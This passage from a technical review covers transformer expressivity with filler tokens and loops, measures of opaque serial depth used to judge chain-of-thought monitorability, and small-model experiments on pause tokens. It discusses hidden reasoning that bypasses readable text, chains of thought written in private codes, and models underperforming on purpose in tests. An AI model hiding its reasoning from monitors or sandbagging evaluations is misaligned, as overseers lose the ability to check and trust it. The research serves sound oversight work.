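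The power of filler is clearer at logarithmic precision. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers of fixed depth with polynomially many dots solve exactly the problems in TC0, even if the same weights must work for every input length. It was already known that these transformers can't solve problems outside TC0, because a question followed by *n*² dots is just a longer input, and a circuit of polynomial size can still simulate the model. The paper's new result is that they can solve every problem in TC0. Intermediate tokens therefore never have to carry information for a problem in TC0, provided that there are enough of them and the model has suitable weights.

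These results hold under quite varied assumptions. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, 2026) found that the type of attention and the width of the vectors make no difference once each position has enough bits to distinguish it from the others. Precision beyond log *n* adds nothing either. However, their proofs use fixed-point arithmetic and may not apply to the floating-point numbers in real models. They conjecture that filler also increases what transformers can compute in the cases that London and Kanade left open. The minimum number of dots a given problem needs is also unknown.

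The limit does not apply to models that mix attention with recurrent layers. A recurrent layer passes a running state from each position to the next, so a path can run through many positions within a single layer, and dots can make it longer. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) proves that such a hybrid with polynomially many dots can solve every problem in NC1. The attention layers rewrite the problem as a list of shuffles of five objects, and a recurrent layer carries out the shuffles by multiplying its state by matrices that swap entries. These matrices must be able to have negative eigenvalues, which the model Olmo Hybrid allows but the hybrids Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not.

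### Searches and chains

Filler tokens suit problems that involve searching over combinations. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) studies filler using one such problem, 3SUM. In its simplest form, the problem is to decide whether a list of digits contains three that add up to a multiple of 10. Written as a logical formula, it has three nested quantifiers: there is an *i*, a *j* and a *k* such that *x*_*i* + *x*_*j* + *x*_*k* is a multiple of 10. The number of triples in a list of *n* digits grows like *n*³, but an attention layer compares positions only in pairs.

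The list 1, 3, 6, 9 has six pairs, so we add six dots. In the first layer, the dot for 1 and 3 computes their sum, 4. In the second, it attends to the list to check for a 6, which is there. In the third, the answer position checks whether any dot had a match. Three layers are enough for a list of any length, but a list of *n* numbers needs about *n*²/2 dots. Pfau and colleagues think that a transformer without filler cannot solve 3SUM on long lists, but this is unproven.

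Merrill and Sabharwal generalize this. A formula with *k* variables gets *n*^*k* dots, one for each way of assigning input positions to the variables, and each level of the formula takes one layer. To evaluate "there is an *i* such that *P*", each dot attends to the *n* dots that agree with it on every variable except *i* and averages their truth values, which gives the fraction of positions *i* for which *P* is true. If the fraction exceeds 1/(2*n*), *P* is true for at least one *i*, and if it exceeds 1 − 1/(2*n*), *P* is true for every *i*. A similar average over two variables, with a threshold of one half, tests whether *P* is true for most pairs. Formulas with these quantifiers can express everything in TC0, which proves the theorem.

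A chain of dependent steps is harder to spread across dots, because each result determines what the next step has to work on. If the chain is short, the model can use the dots to check every possible history at once. Suppose the ball's starting position is known and four swaps follow. The ball has five possible positions after each swap, so there are 5⁴ = 625 possible histories, with one dot for each. With four attention heads, the model can retrieve all four swaps at each dot in one layer and check that dot's history against them. Exactly one history matches, and in the next layer the answer position copies the ball's final position from that history's dot.

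With 625 filler dots, a transformer can compute four dependent swaps in two layers. For 20 swaps, the same method needs 95 trillion dots. With polynomially many dots, it can handle only a number of swaps proportional to log *n* at a time. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no method using polynomially many dots can process lists of every length in a fixed number of layers.

### Letting the depth grow

Unlike filler tokens, extra layers increase the number of steps a transformer can compute in sequence. A depth proportional to log *n* is enough to track the cups and to decide whether a path joins two points in a graph. If the standard conjectures hold, no fixed depth can do either for all inputs.

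Merrill and Sabharwal's method for networks needs filler as well as depth. For a network of *n* points, the input has *n*² tokens, one for each pair of points, followed by *n*³ dots, one for each triple. Suppose the token for each pair already records whether a path of at most four links connects the first point to the second. At the dot for (*i*, *k*, *j*), the model checks whether such paths lead from *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j*. At the token for (*i*, *j*), it then checks whether any *k* passed. If one did, a path of at most eight links leads from *i* to *j*. Two layers therefore double the length of the paths the model can detect, and 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers are enough for the whole problem. Some attention heads must attend to later positions, but a model with a causal mask can simulate them with more filler.

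By this formula, 32 layers can handle a network of 128 points, with about two million dots. With 80 layers, the depth would be enough for two billion points, but the method would need about 10^28 dots, so the amount of filler limits a large model much more than the number of layers does.

In their paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomially many dots and a block of layers looped about (log *n*)^*d* times solve exactly the problems in TC^*d*. This class is defined like TC0, except that circuit depth may grow like (log *n*)^*d*. With *d* = 1, it already includes connectivity, evaluating logical formulas and multiplying long lists of matrices. Together, the TC^*d* classes make up NC, the problems that many processors can solve in time polynomial in log *n*. Such a transformer cannot compute the output of an arbitrary circuit unless NC equals P.

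Experiments support the advantage of depth over width. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to compose random shuffles of five objects and measured the longest list each could handle with at least 95% accuracy. At a fixed width, handling *n* shuffles required about 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8 layers. On this fit, six layers can handle about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 310. When they instead varied the width of six-layer models, each doubling added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of about 2^49 to handle 310 shuffles, although four widths are too few to extrapolate this far with confidence.

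### Four ways to spend more computation

A developer can give a model more computation for each answer by widening its vectors, adding filler tokens, adding layers or letting it write out a chain of thought. The table assumes logarithmic precision.

| Extra resource | Longest path | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Width polynomial in *n* | Constant | Only problems in TC0 |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Constant | Exactly TC0 |
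| Depth proportional to log *n*, with polynomially many filler tokens | Proportional to log *n* | Exactly TC1, including the cups and connectivity |
| Written steps proportional to log *n* | Proportional to log *n* | Only problems in TC0 |
| Polynomially many written steps | Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P |

Serial work requires a long path of dependent computations, but a long path alone is not enough. A logarithmic number of written steps gives a path about as long as logarithmic depth does, but doesn't enlarge the class of problems a transformer can solve. Each written step passes on a single token, while each extra layer passes on the hidden states at every position.

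Extra width and filler tokens both add parallel computation, but filler reuses the same weights at every position, so a longer input doesn't require a larger model. Filler is also faster than written steps, because a model can process all the filler tokens at once but has to generate written steps one token at a time.

Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare loops with written steps. Each loop can evaluate every gate at one level of a circuit, so the number of loops needed grows with the circuit's depth, while the number of written steps grows with its size. In their experiment with lists of 64 shuffles, a looped transformer reached 100% accuracy with six loops. A transformer with a chain of thought scored 0.8% with 16 written steps and 100% with 32. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4%, while 64 written steps gave 82.5%.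 These counts somewhat favor the loops, since each loop reprocesses the whole sequence and so does far more arithmetic than a written step. Xu and Sato defend the comparison by arguing that a loop and a written step take a similar time on modern hardware.

Written steps may have one advantage over loops, because sampling tokens at random lets a chain of thought carry out randomised algorithms. For example, it can use random trials to estimate how many solutions a problem has. Xu and Sato prove that deterministic loops cannot match this if some quantities have efficient randomised approximations but no efficient deterministic ones. Many theorists expect that no such quantities exist, because they believe that randomness adds little to the power of efficient algorithms.

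A model can also divide one calculation between loops and text. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs a looped transformer that simulates a Turing machine by way of a simpler machine, running one step of the simpler machine in each loop. If it loops 100 times per token, it writes a hundredth as many tokens as it would with one loop per token, and its text records only every hundredth state. The length of a written trace therefore need not measure how much serial work the model did. The construction assumes that the input is already in the cache in a suitable form, and Zhou and Lu present the implications for practical models as conjectures.

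### Short chains on a real model

Filler tokens may still help with some multi-step questions. The forum post *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* makes the path-counting argument, and a reply below it qualifies that argument. A model that can't do a step in three layers by default may be able to do it within those same three layers if it can spread the work over many filler positions.

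Suppose a model has 12 layers and normally needs four for each step of a problem, so it can complete three dependent steps in a forward pass. If filler tokens let it do each step in three layers, it can complete four, although the longest path still has 12 layers. A gain from filler on a multi-step task would therefore be evidence against the bound only if no method could fit the task into the model's layers. Nobody has proved that for the short problems in typical tests, and the known constructions fit 64 cup swaps into 32 layers.

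One reason models may use their layers inefficiently is that they can do much of their parallel work only where the text gives them a position for it. In an example from the same discussion, a model reads a list of cities that begins with Paris, Washington DC and London, and then has to name the country of the second city. It can look up each country as it reads the city's name, so at the end it only has to retrieve one. If it had to produce a list of capitals without writing it out and then give the 23rd, the task would need little serial depth, but the text would provide no positions for the work, though filler tokens could.

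The order in which a model stores its knowledge can also make it inefficient. Without writing anything down, a model asked when Barack Obama's wife was born must first identify Michelle Obama and then look up her date of birth in a higher layer. If the layers that hold the date come before the ones that identify her, the remaining layers can't look it up. Adding dots doesn't help, because they go through the same layers in the same order. If the model writes her name, the name enters at the first layer and can then reach the layers that hold the date.

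## Measuring the hidden serial depth of real architectures

The theorems don't establish how many sequential steps a particular model can complete between one token and the next. The number of layers is only a rough guide, because it is unclear whether a normalisation step, for example, should count as a layer, and because an attention layer takes more sequential steps than a linear one.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed using circuit depth instead. Their circuits carry numbers rather than bits. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or apply a function to a single number. Each gate counts as one step. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in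 pairs, and so on.

A model usually needs many forward passes to produce an answer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues join them into one large circuit and mark the nodes that people can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, these are the input tokens and every token the model generates. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between one marked node and the next, in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, because otherwise a huge, shallow lookup table could replace any network.

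Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably intractable. But the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth, so all the figures below are upper bounds.

### A small network and the Gemma 3 models

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

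In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes two steps. The four neurons run in parallel, so they add no depth. Each neuron in the second layer takes four steps, because it multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products (two steps) and applies the ReLU (one step). The output multiplies and adds in the same way but has no ReLU, so it takes three steps. The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With eight neurons in each hidden layer, it would be only 11, because each of the two sums would take one more step.

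The same method gives the following bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. *T* is the number of tokens in the context.

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

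In the 1B model, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four attend to the whole context, and each has a depth of 181 at 32,768 tokens. The input and output stages add 48. Doubling the context adds eight steps, because only the four whole-context layers sum over all of it, twice each. Nearly half of the 169 steps in a typical layer come from normalisation, which mostly rescales vectors.

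Such calculations take hours by hand, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does them in seconds. Its bounds for Gemma 3 are 27% to 29% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some shortcuts.

### How the design changes the depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also derived formulas for other designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of the vectors, *T* the number of tokens and *K* the number of latent steps. The formulas omit constant factors.

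| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Latent reasoning | *K* · *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Text diffusion, if people can read every draft | The depth of one forward pass |
| A memory that stores vectors between queries | No limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

In a standard transformer, an opaque path can cross each layer only once. With recurrent layers, the path also gains depth as it moves from one token position to the next. In latent reasoning, the model uses its final hidden state as the next input instead of a token. The path can then return to the first layer without passing through text, so every latent step adds the depth of a whole forward pass. A model that can store vectors and retrieve them in later queries can extend the same opaque computation indefinitely.

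### Tokens rooted in natural language

All these results depend on which nodes count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use a node to answer questions about the model's reasoning, and whether training shaped the node to imitate human text. They acknowledge that the decision will often require judgement.

A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, wanted a rule that developers could apply before they train a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a node as rooted in natural language if it meets three conditions:

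- Pre-training taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The node outputs only tokens that got their meaning from pre-training, apart from a few with a defined function, such as marking the end of a text. This excludes hidden states, blends of several tokens and newly learned symbols.
- The developer has not changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example by training it to encode its hidden states as text and decode them again.

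Training therefore must not send gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights, back through the node from later steps. Otherwise, training could adjust the node's output to suit later layers until it no longer meant what the text appeared to mean. Ordinary reinforcement learning and training on another model's outputs don't break this rule.

Sheffield and colleagues call the longest path between such nodes NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a sequence of *S* tokens, they give the approximation

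NLS depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the depth comes from long sums. Attention sums over *d* numbers to form the queries and keys, about 128 to compare a query with a key, *S* to combine the values and *d* again for its output. The feed-forward network sums over *d* numbers and then 4*d*. The 128 adds seven steps and the factor of four adds two, and smaller operations account for the other eight in the constant 17.

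### A worked example

For a model with 60 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the vector and context lengths are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Doubling the vector length would add 240 steps, doubling the context would add 60, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,160.

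The next table shows what happens over 1,000 steps of reasoning, whether the model writes a token at each step or not.

| Design | Longest opaque path | Total serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5,160 | 5.16 million |
| All layers run twice per token | 10,320 | 10.32 million |
| Latent reasoning | 5.16 million | 5.16 million |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 5.16 million | 5.16 million |

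A standard transformer also does millions of steps in sequence, but a written token interrupts the sequence after every 5,160 steps. COCONUT, a latent-reasoning method from Meta, removes these interruptions by feeding the hidden state back into the model instead of a token. If the model also ran its layers twice, its opaque path would be 10.32 million steps long.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the text but add a second channel between steps. At each step, the model combines the sampled token with the top hidden state from the previous step and feeds the result into the first layer. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token and, as Wang and colleagues point out, doesn't increase the total serial depth of writing an answer. But the serial path can now bypass the tokens, so the model could write 1,000 readable tokens while running an opaque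 calculation that spans all of them.

Looping increases depth only if the developer doesn't remove layers to compensate. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from a 48-layer design, halved the number of layers and ran each one twice, so the number of layer executions stayed at 48. They then enlarged the model to 27 layers, or 54 executions.

Designs that loop only a middle block can also offset more loops with fewer layers. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that all execute 20 layers per token, so the middle block has only two layers when it loops eight times. Gao and colleagues list other looped models, including Ouro with four loops and Huginn with 32.

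Even a few loops can create a very long opaque path if they share a key-value cache. The first loop at one token can then read what the last loop stored at the previous token, so the computation returns to the first loop without passing through text. Sheffield and colleagues note that this variant's depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Limiting the loops per token is therefore not enough to limit opaque depth, a point that has come up in the debate over GPT-6 Astra's architecture.

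### Why the two sets of figures don't match

For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 at the same context length. The results differ mainly because the two groups make different assumptions about what a single gate can do.

Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they build the model's weights into the gates. One gate can therefore multiply two numbers by their weights, add the products and apply a ReLU, which takes three steps under the other definition. They also run most of the normalisation in parallel with other computation. Their approximation gives 1,976 for this model, close to their detailed count, although the model doesn't meet all of the approximation's assumptions.

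The definitions can give very different depths for the same network. The small network above maps one number to one number, so under Sheffield and colleagues' definition a single gate can replace the whole network, which reduces its depth from 9 to 1.

Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, and even under one definition the result depends on how hard someone has looked for shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that companies report each model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both depths calculated the same way.

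### The trend in open-weight models

Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models. NLS depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. A model with ten times as many active parameters would have only about 1.8 times the NLS depth.

No open-weight model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They found that NLS depth has grown little in recent years, except very recently with Kimi-K3. Developers have instead increased serial computation by having models write longer chains of thought.

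Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, and active parameters grow with the square root of compute, depth will increase by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Running every layer twice would double depth immediately. Replacing 1,000 written tokens with latent steps would increase depth as much as more than 30 years of growth at that rate.

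### What a high figure does and doesn't imply

An upper bound on serial depth can rule out a long hidden calculation, but it can't show that a model is able to do one. The model may never learn to use its depth, just as transformers often fail to learn parity. There may also be a much shallower circuit that nobody has found.

The full-bandwidth transformer may be an example of both. To train it efficiently, Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the model several times, and each pass carries the feedback one token further. They found that passes after the third hardly changed the hidden states or predictions. If three passes reproduce the outputs closely enough, a circuit about three times as deep as one forward pass can replace the 1,000-step path. In that case, the trained model's true depth is far lower than its architecture suggests. A model that learned to use feedback over longer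 stretches might need more passes.

Sheffield and colleagues accept that depth is only a proxy for what a model can work out silently. They defend it partly because direct tests also have problems. A model may not try hard to answer without written reasoning, or may underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning can overcome this, but it may also teach the model new abilities. Depth can also inform the decision to train a model, before there is anything to test. Redwood Research proposes outside verification of depth figures for all models near the frontier, including internal prototypes, and accepts tests without a chain of thought as an additional or alternative measure.

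Depth also does not measure parallel work. A thousand agents exchanging hidden states could do far more opaque computation than one agent, even if their longest serial path were the same length. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in such a system.

### Long chains of trivial steps

Depth counts every step equally, however little it contributes to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high NLS depth for its design because each of its 61 layers twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a set of 16 numbers. Each run takes about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200 across all layers. The procedure has no learned parameters, so it can't hide any dangerous reasoning. Without it, the longest remaining path is 25% shorter.

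Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. They argue that a company could justify leaving out such a procedure by disclosing only how much computation and how many learned parameters it uses. Gates with 256-bit inputs would also solve this case, since two inputs could hold all 16 numbers and one gate could do the whole procedure. But gates that large could also absorb small learned parts of the network, so the definition would have to stop treating weights as built in. Sheffield and colleagues think a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it.

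Automatically calculated bounds can also include trivial depth that comes from extra layers or a longer context. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave a serial depth bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. They concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary models with a similar number of active parameters. But their example had only 28 layers and a context of 512 tokens, while the 12B Gemma model they compared it with had 48 layers and a context of 128,000 tokens.

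The same program later gave the opposite result for Gemma 4, with a serial depth of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a larger dense one. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain that the mixture-of-experts figure includes a step that sorts tokens by expert. The sorting only makes the model run faster, and the model undoes it afterwards.

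Kimi-K3 is a harder case because some of its layers are recurrent. But a circuit can combine their updates in parallel, much as it can merge neighbouring shuffles of the cups, so the depth grows moderately rather than in proportion to the number of tokens. Sheffield and colleagues consider this depth a real concern for monitoring, though probably a smaller one than the same depth from stacked layers.

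### Who decides what is readable

A model's hidden serial depth can depend heavily on which nodes count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the draft tokens and a vector for each position. Engels and colleagues calculate a depth of 23,571 if people can interpret what it passes on, and 608,016 if they can't. These are 1.1 and 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would reduce the larger figure by about two thirds.

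To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited the information in each vector to tokens the model considered at least 3% likely. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed about the same. More than 85% of those tokens matched or resembled a word at or near the same position in the final text. They conclude that the drafts are largely interpretable, but acknowledge that the argument isn't conclusive.

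The drafts also don't fully explain the reasoning. If one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next as 7, a reader can see that the model changed its answer but not why. Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as deep because its vectors are not rooted in natural language. They also expect methods for interpreting such vectors to work less well as models grow.

The two definitions conflict even more directly over models that feed back a weighted blend of several likely tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the blend interpretable because it still consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never saw such blends in pre-training. For 1,000 steps of the 60-layer model, the depth is 5,160 if the blend counts as interpretable and 5.16 million if it doesn't.

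The chain of thought can also become unreadable without affecting the figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that current reasoning models probably still write interpretable text, but warn that much more reinforcement learning could change this. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, a chain of thought that becomes garbled during training still counts as rooted in natural language. They chose this rule because nobody can know before training whether the text will stay legible. Requiring legibility would also encourage companies to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful.

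They considered requiring a model to perform equally well when a second model paraphrases its reasoning, which would destroy most private codes. Because this too can only be checked after training, they left it out of the definition, but they recommend that companies measure it anyway. Without this requirement, a model that wrote a million tokens in a private code would have the same NLS depth as one that wrote them in plain English.

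## Small models trained to use filler tokens or to drop their written steps

Researchers have tested whether training can teach a model to do without written steps, a question the theorems and depth figures don't answer. They have mostly used small models, with tasks they designed and training data they controlled.

### 3SUM with and without dots

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues tested whether a model could use dots as filler in place of a chain of thought. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had earlier done no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics tests, but those tests may not have contained problems that filler could help with. They therefore chose 3SUM, a problem that splits into parts a model can compute in parallel.

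In their version, each item in the list has several digits, and three items must add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. Take the items 01, 10, 73 and 27. The last three qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The chain of thought lists the sum of every pair, added without carrying: 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. The fourth sum, 83, is 10 + 73, and adding 27 completes the triple. In the filler condition, dots replace the pair sums. In the immediate-answer condition, the answer comes straight after the list of items.

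Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. For the filler model, half the examples contained the chain of thought and half contained dots. The immediate-answer model trained only on immediate answers and made 25 passes through its data instead of five.

With six items of three digits each, a model could learn the task with filler tokens or by answering immediately. With 12 items, models still scored 100% with either filler or a written chain of thought, but the immediate-answer model scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. Longer items also made filler more useful. With eight items, the filler model outperformed the immediate-answer model only when each item had at least six digits.

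The failure at 12 items doesn't prove that a four-layer model can't solve lists of that length directly. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough theoretical estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 items, though they consider the estimate unrealistic because it ignores the limits of learning. The experiment shows that dots made the problem learnable for this model, but leaves open whether some set of weights could solve it without them.

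In the other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model has to count the pairs of digits that add up to a multiple of 10. The list 3, 7, 5, 2 contains one such pair. The experimenter adds an offset to each digit, say 4, 1, 8 and 6, and keeps only the last digit of each sum, so the model receives 7, 8, 3 and 8, followed by a token that identifies the offsets. The model can't undo the offsets while it reads the list, because it doesn't yet know which of ten possible sets applies. The chain of thought restores the original digits, while the filler only repeats the scrambled list with dots in between.

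The best of five runs scored 95.1% with a chain of thought, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with an immediate answer. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%, and models reached 75% early in training, so the immediate-answer model had learned little of the method. Results varied considerably between runs, so these figures show what training can achieve rather than its usual result.

### Checking that the dots were doing something

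Pfau and colleagues tested whether a model that scores well in the filler condition uses the dots. They froze all but the final attention layer of a model trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots, then retrained that layer several times, each time with a different share of the dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the expected pairwise method, since 14 items form 91 pairs, about half the number of dots.

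The retrained layer might have been solving the task itself, so they repeated the test on lists of ten single digits, which a model can solve without filler. On these lists, the layer reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the dots. It needed many dots only when the task was hard, which suggests that the hidden states at the dots contained useful results. The test doesn't show what the model computed at any particular dot.

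### Which examples taught the skill

When Pfau and colleagues trained models only on dots and answers, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no higher than when models answered immediately. To do better, the models needed training examples with written steps, and the type of steps mattered.

A model that learns to write the sum of 10 and 73 at some position has to combine the two there. Because the sum depends only on the question, the model can also combine them when the position holds a filler dot.

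Pfau and colleagues also tried a chain closer to how a person might work. It looks for triples whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and checks the second digits only for those, so each step depends on what the previous steps found. With 15, 75, 22 and 13, the first three items pass the first check but fail the second, because 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. The last three pass both. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these chains and dots did not learn to use the dots. The remaining model scored above 95% on lists of ten items but still scored 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it hardly relied on them.

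People's written reasoning mostly resembles this second kind of chain, so ordinary text gives a model few examples of how to divide a problem among dots. The dots themselves also provide no feedback on what to compute. Pfau and colleagues therefore thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they warned against assuming the same of larger models.

The warning was justified, because *Reading Between the Dots* and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) report that filler tokens help large open-weight models on some tasks without special training. Pretraining on varied text can evidently teach something that a small model didn't learn from one narrow dataset.

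### Pause tokens in pretraining and fine-tuning

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, had already tried to teach a model to use filler tokens during pretraining. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of web text with pause tokens inserted at random. The pauses made up about a tenth of each sequence, and the model did not have to predict them. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer, and compared it with models that had pauses in only one stage of training or in neither. Where they tried both 10 and 50 pauses, the table gives the better result.

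| Task | No pauses | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (general knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

Training with pauses in both stages improved eight of the nine scores. Using them only in pretraining, with none at test time, clearly helped on only two tasks, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the extra positions at test time. Adding ordinary dots to a model trained without pauses did not help. Goyal and colleagues conjectured that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation.

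The one-point gain in mathematics is about as large as the variation between runs. The gain on SQuAD is much larger, but it disappeared in a model with 130 million parameters. SQuAD answers are taken directly from a passage in the prompt, so the pauses may have helped the model search the passage rather than reason in steps. The experiment did not examine what the model computed at the pauses.

Later fine-tuning studies had mixed results at first. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on two-digit multiplication. A similar kind of token raised its accuracy from 0% to 7%, while a chain of thought raised it to 92%. The 0% baseline suggests their training was generally weak, since other researchers got a small GPT-2 model to answer 29% of four-digit problems directly. In *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*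 (2024), 32 pause tokens raised a two-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 21.4% to 22.4% but made its text predictions worse.

In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) showed that pauses can help even when they are first introduced in fine-tuning. They put three pauses after every token of web text and fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.36, compared with 10.67 after fine-tuning without pauses. It fell to 10.13 when the model could output "don't know" to postpone its prediction to the next pause.

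Galashov and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the earlier one partly because they used pauses systematically and made each pause in a row distinct. Vennam and colleagues had found a related problem in which a single shared token vector barely changed during training, whereas two distinct vectors received much clearer training signals. But lower perplexity on web text doesn't show that a model can replace written reasoning with pauses.

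Some of the gains may also come from something other than extra computation. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that pauses before the answer lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 0.9 points and raised its average programming score by 1.4, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Pauses at the ends of reasoning steps or lines of code raised both averages by 2.5 points.

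Kim and colleagues argue that pauses help a model keep what it learned earlier. In a small synthetic test, a model trained on a new set of sequences forgot the old set much less if a pause followed every token. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the model generated its practice answers without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when they updated the weights. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy in mathematics still rose by 1.3 points. A gain from training with pauses therefore does not by itself show that a model computes anything useful at them.

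### Learning parity with hints

London and Kanade proved that pauses make some transformers more powerful, and they also ran an experiment on parity. They trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads to decide whether strings of 20 to 300 bits contained an odd number of 1s. With a causal mask and an immediate answer, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Without the mask, it stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. A model with the causal mask and one pause per bit did best. Like the dots in the three-bit parity circuit, the pauses add positions that can read the whole string.

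None of the models learned parity from the final answer alone, even on short strings, so London and Kanade added training labels that they call hints. At the *j*th pause, the label is 1 if the string contains at least *j* ones. For 1011, the labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The unmasked model got the same kind of hint at the bit positions. The masked model without pauses couldn't use these hints because its earlier positions have no access to later bits. Its labels gave the running parity instead, which is 1, 1, 0 and 1 for the same string.

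The two masked models therefore differed in both their hints and their number of positions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the pauses. The comparison between the unmasked model and the one with pauses is cleaner. The hints also trained the model to output its intermediate results at the pauses, which made those results less hidden than in 3SUM. Anyone inspecting the outputs could read them, although the model did not receive them as input.

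### Removing the written steps

A model can also learn to drop its written steps without filler in their place. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) achieved this by gradually deleting the chain of thought during training. To multiply 12 by 34, a model first learns to write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number in reverse order. The experimenters then remove tokens from the start of the chain and continue training, repeating this until the model gives the answer directly after the question.

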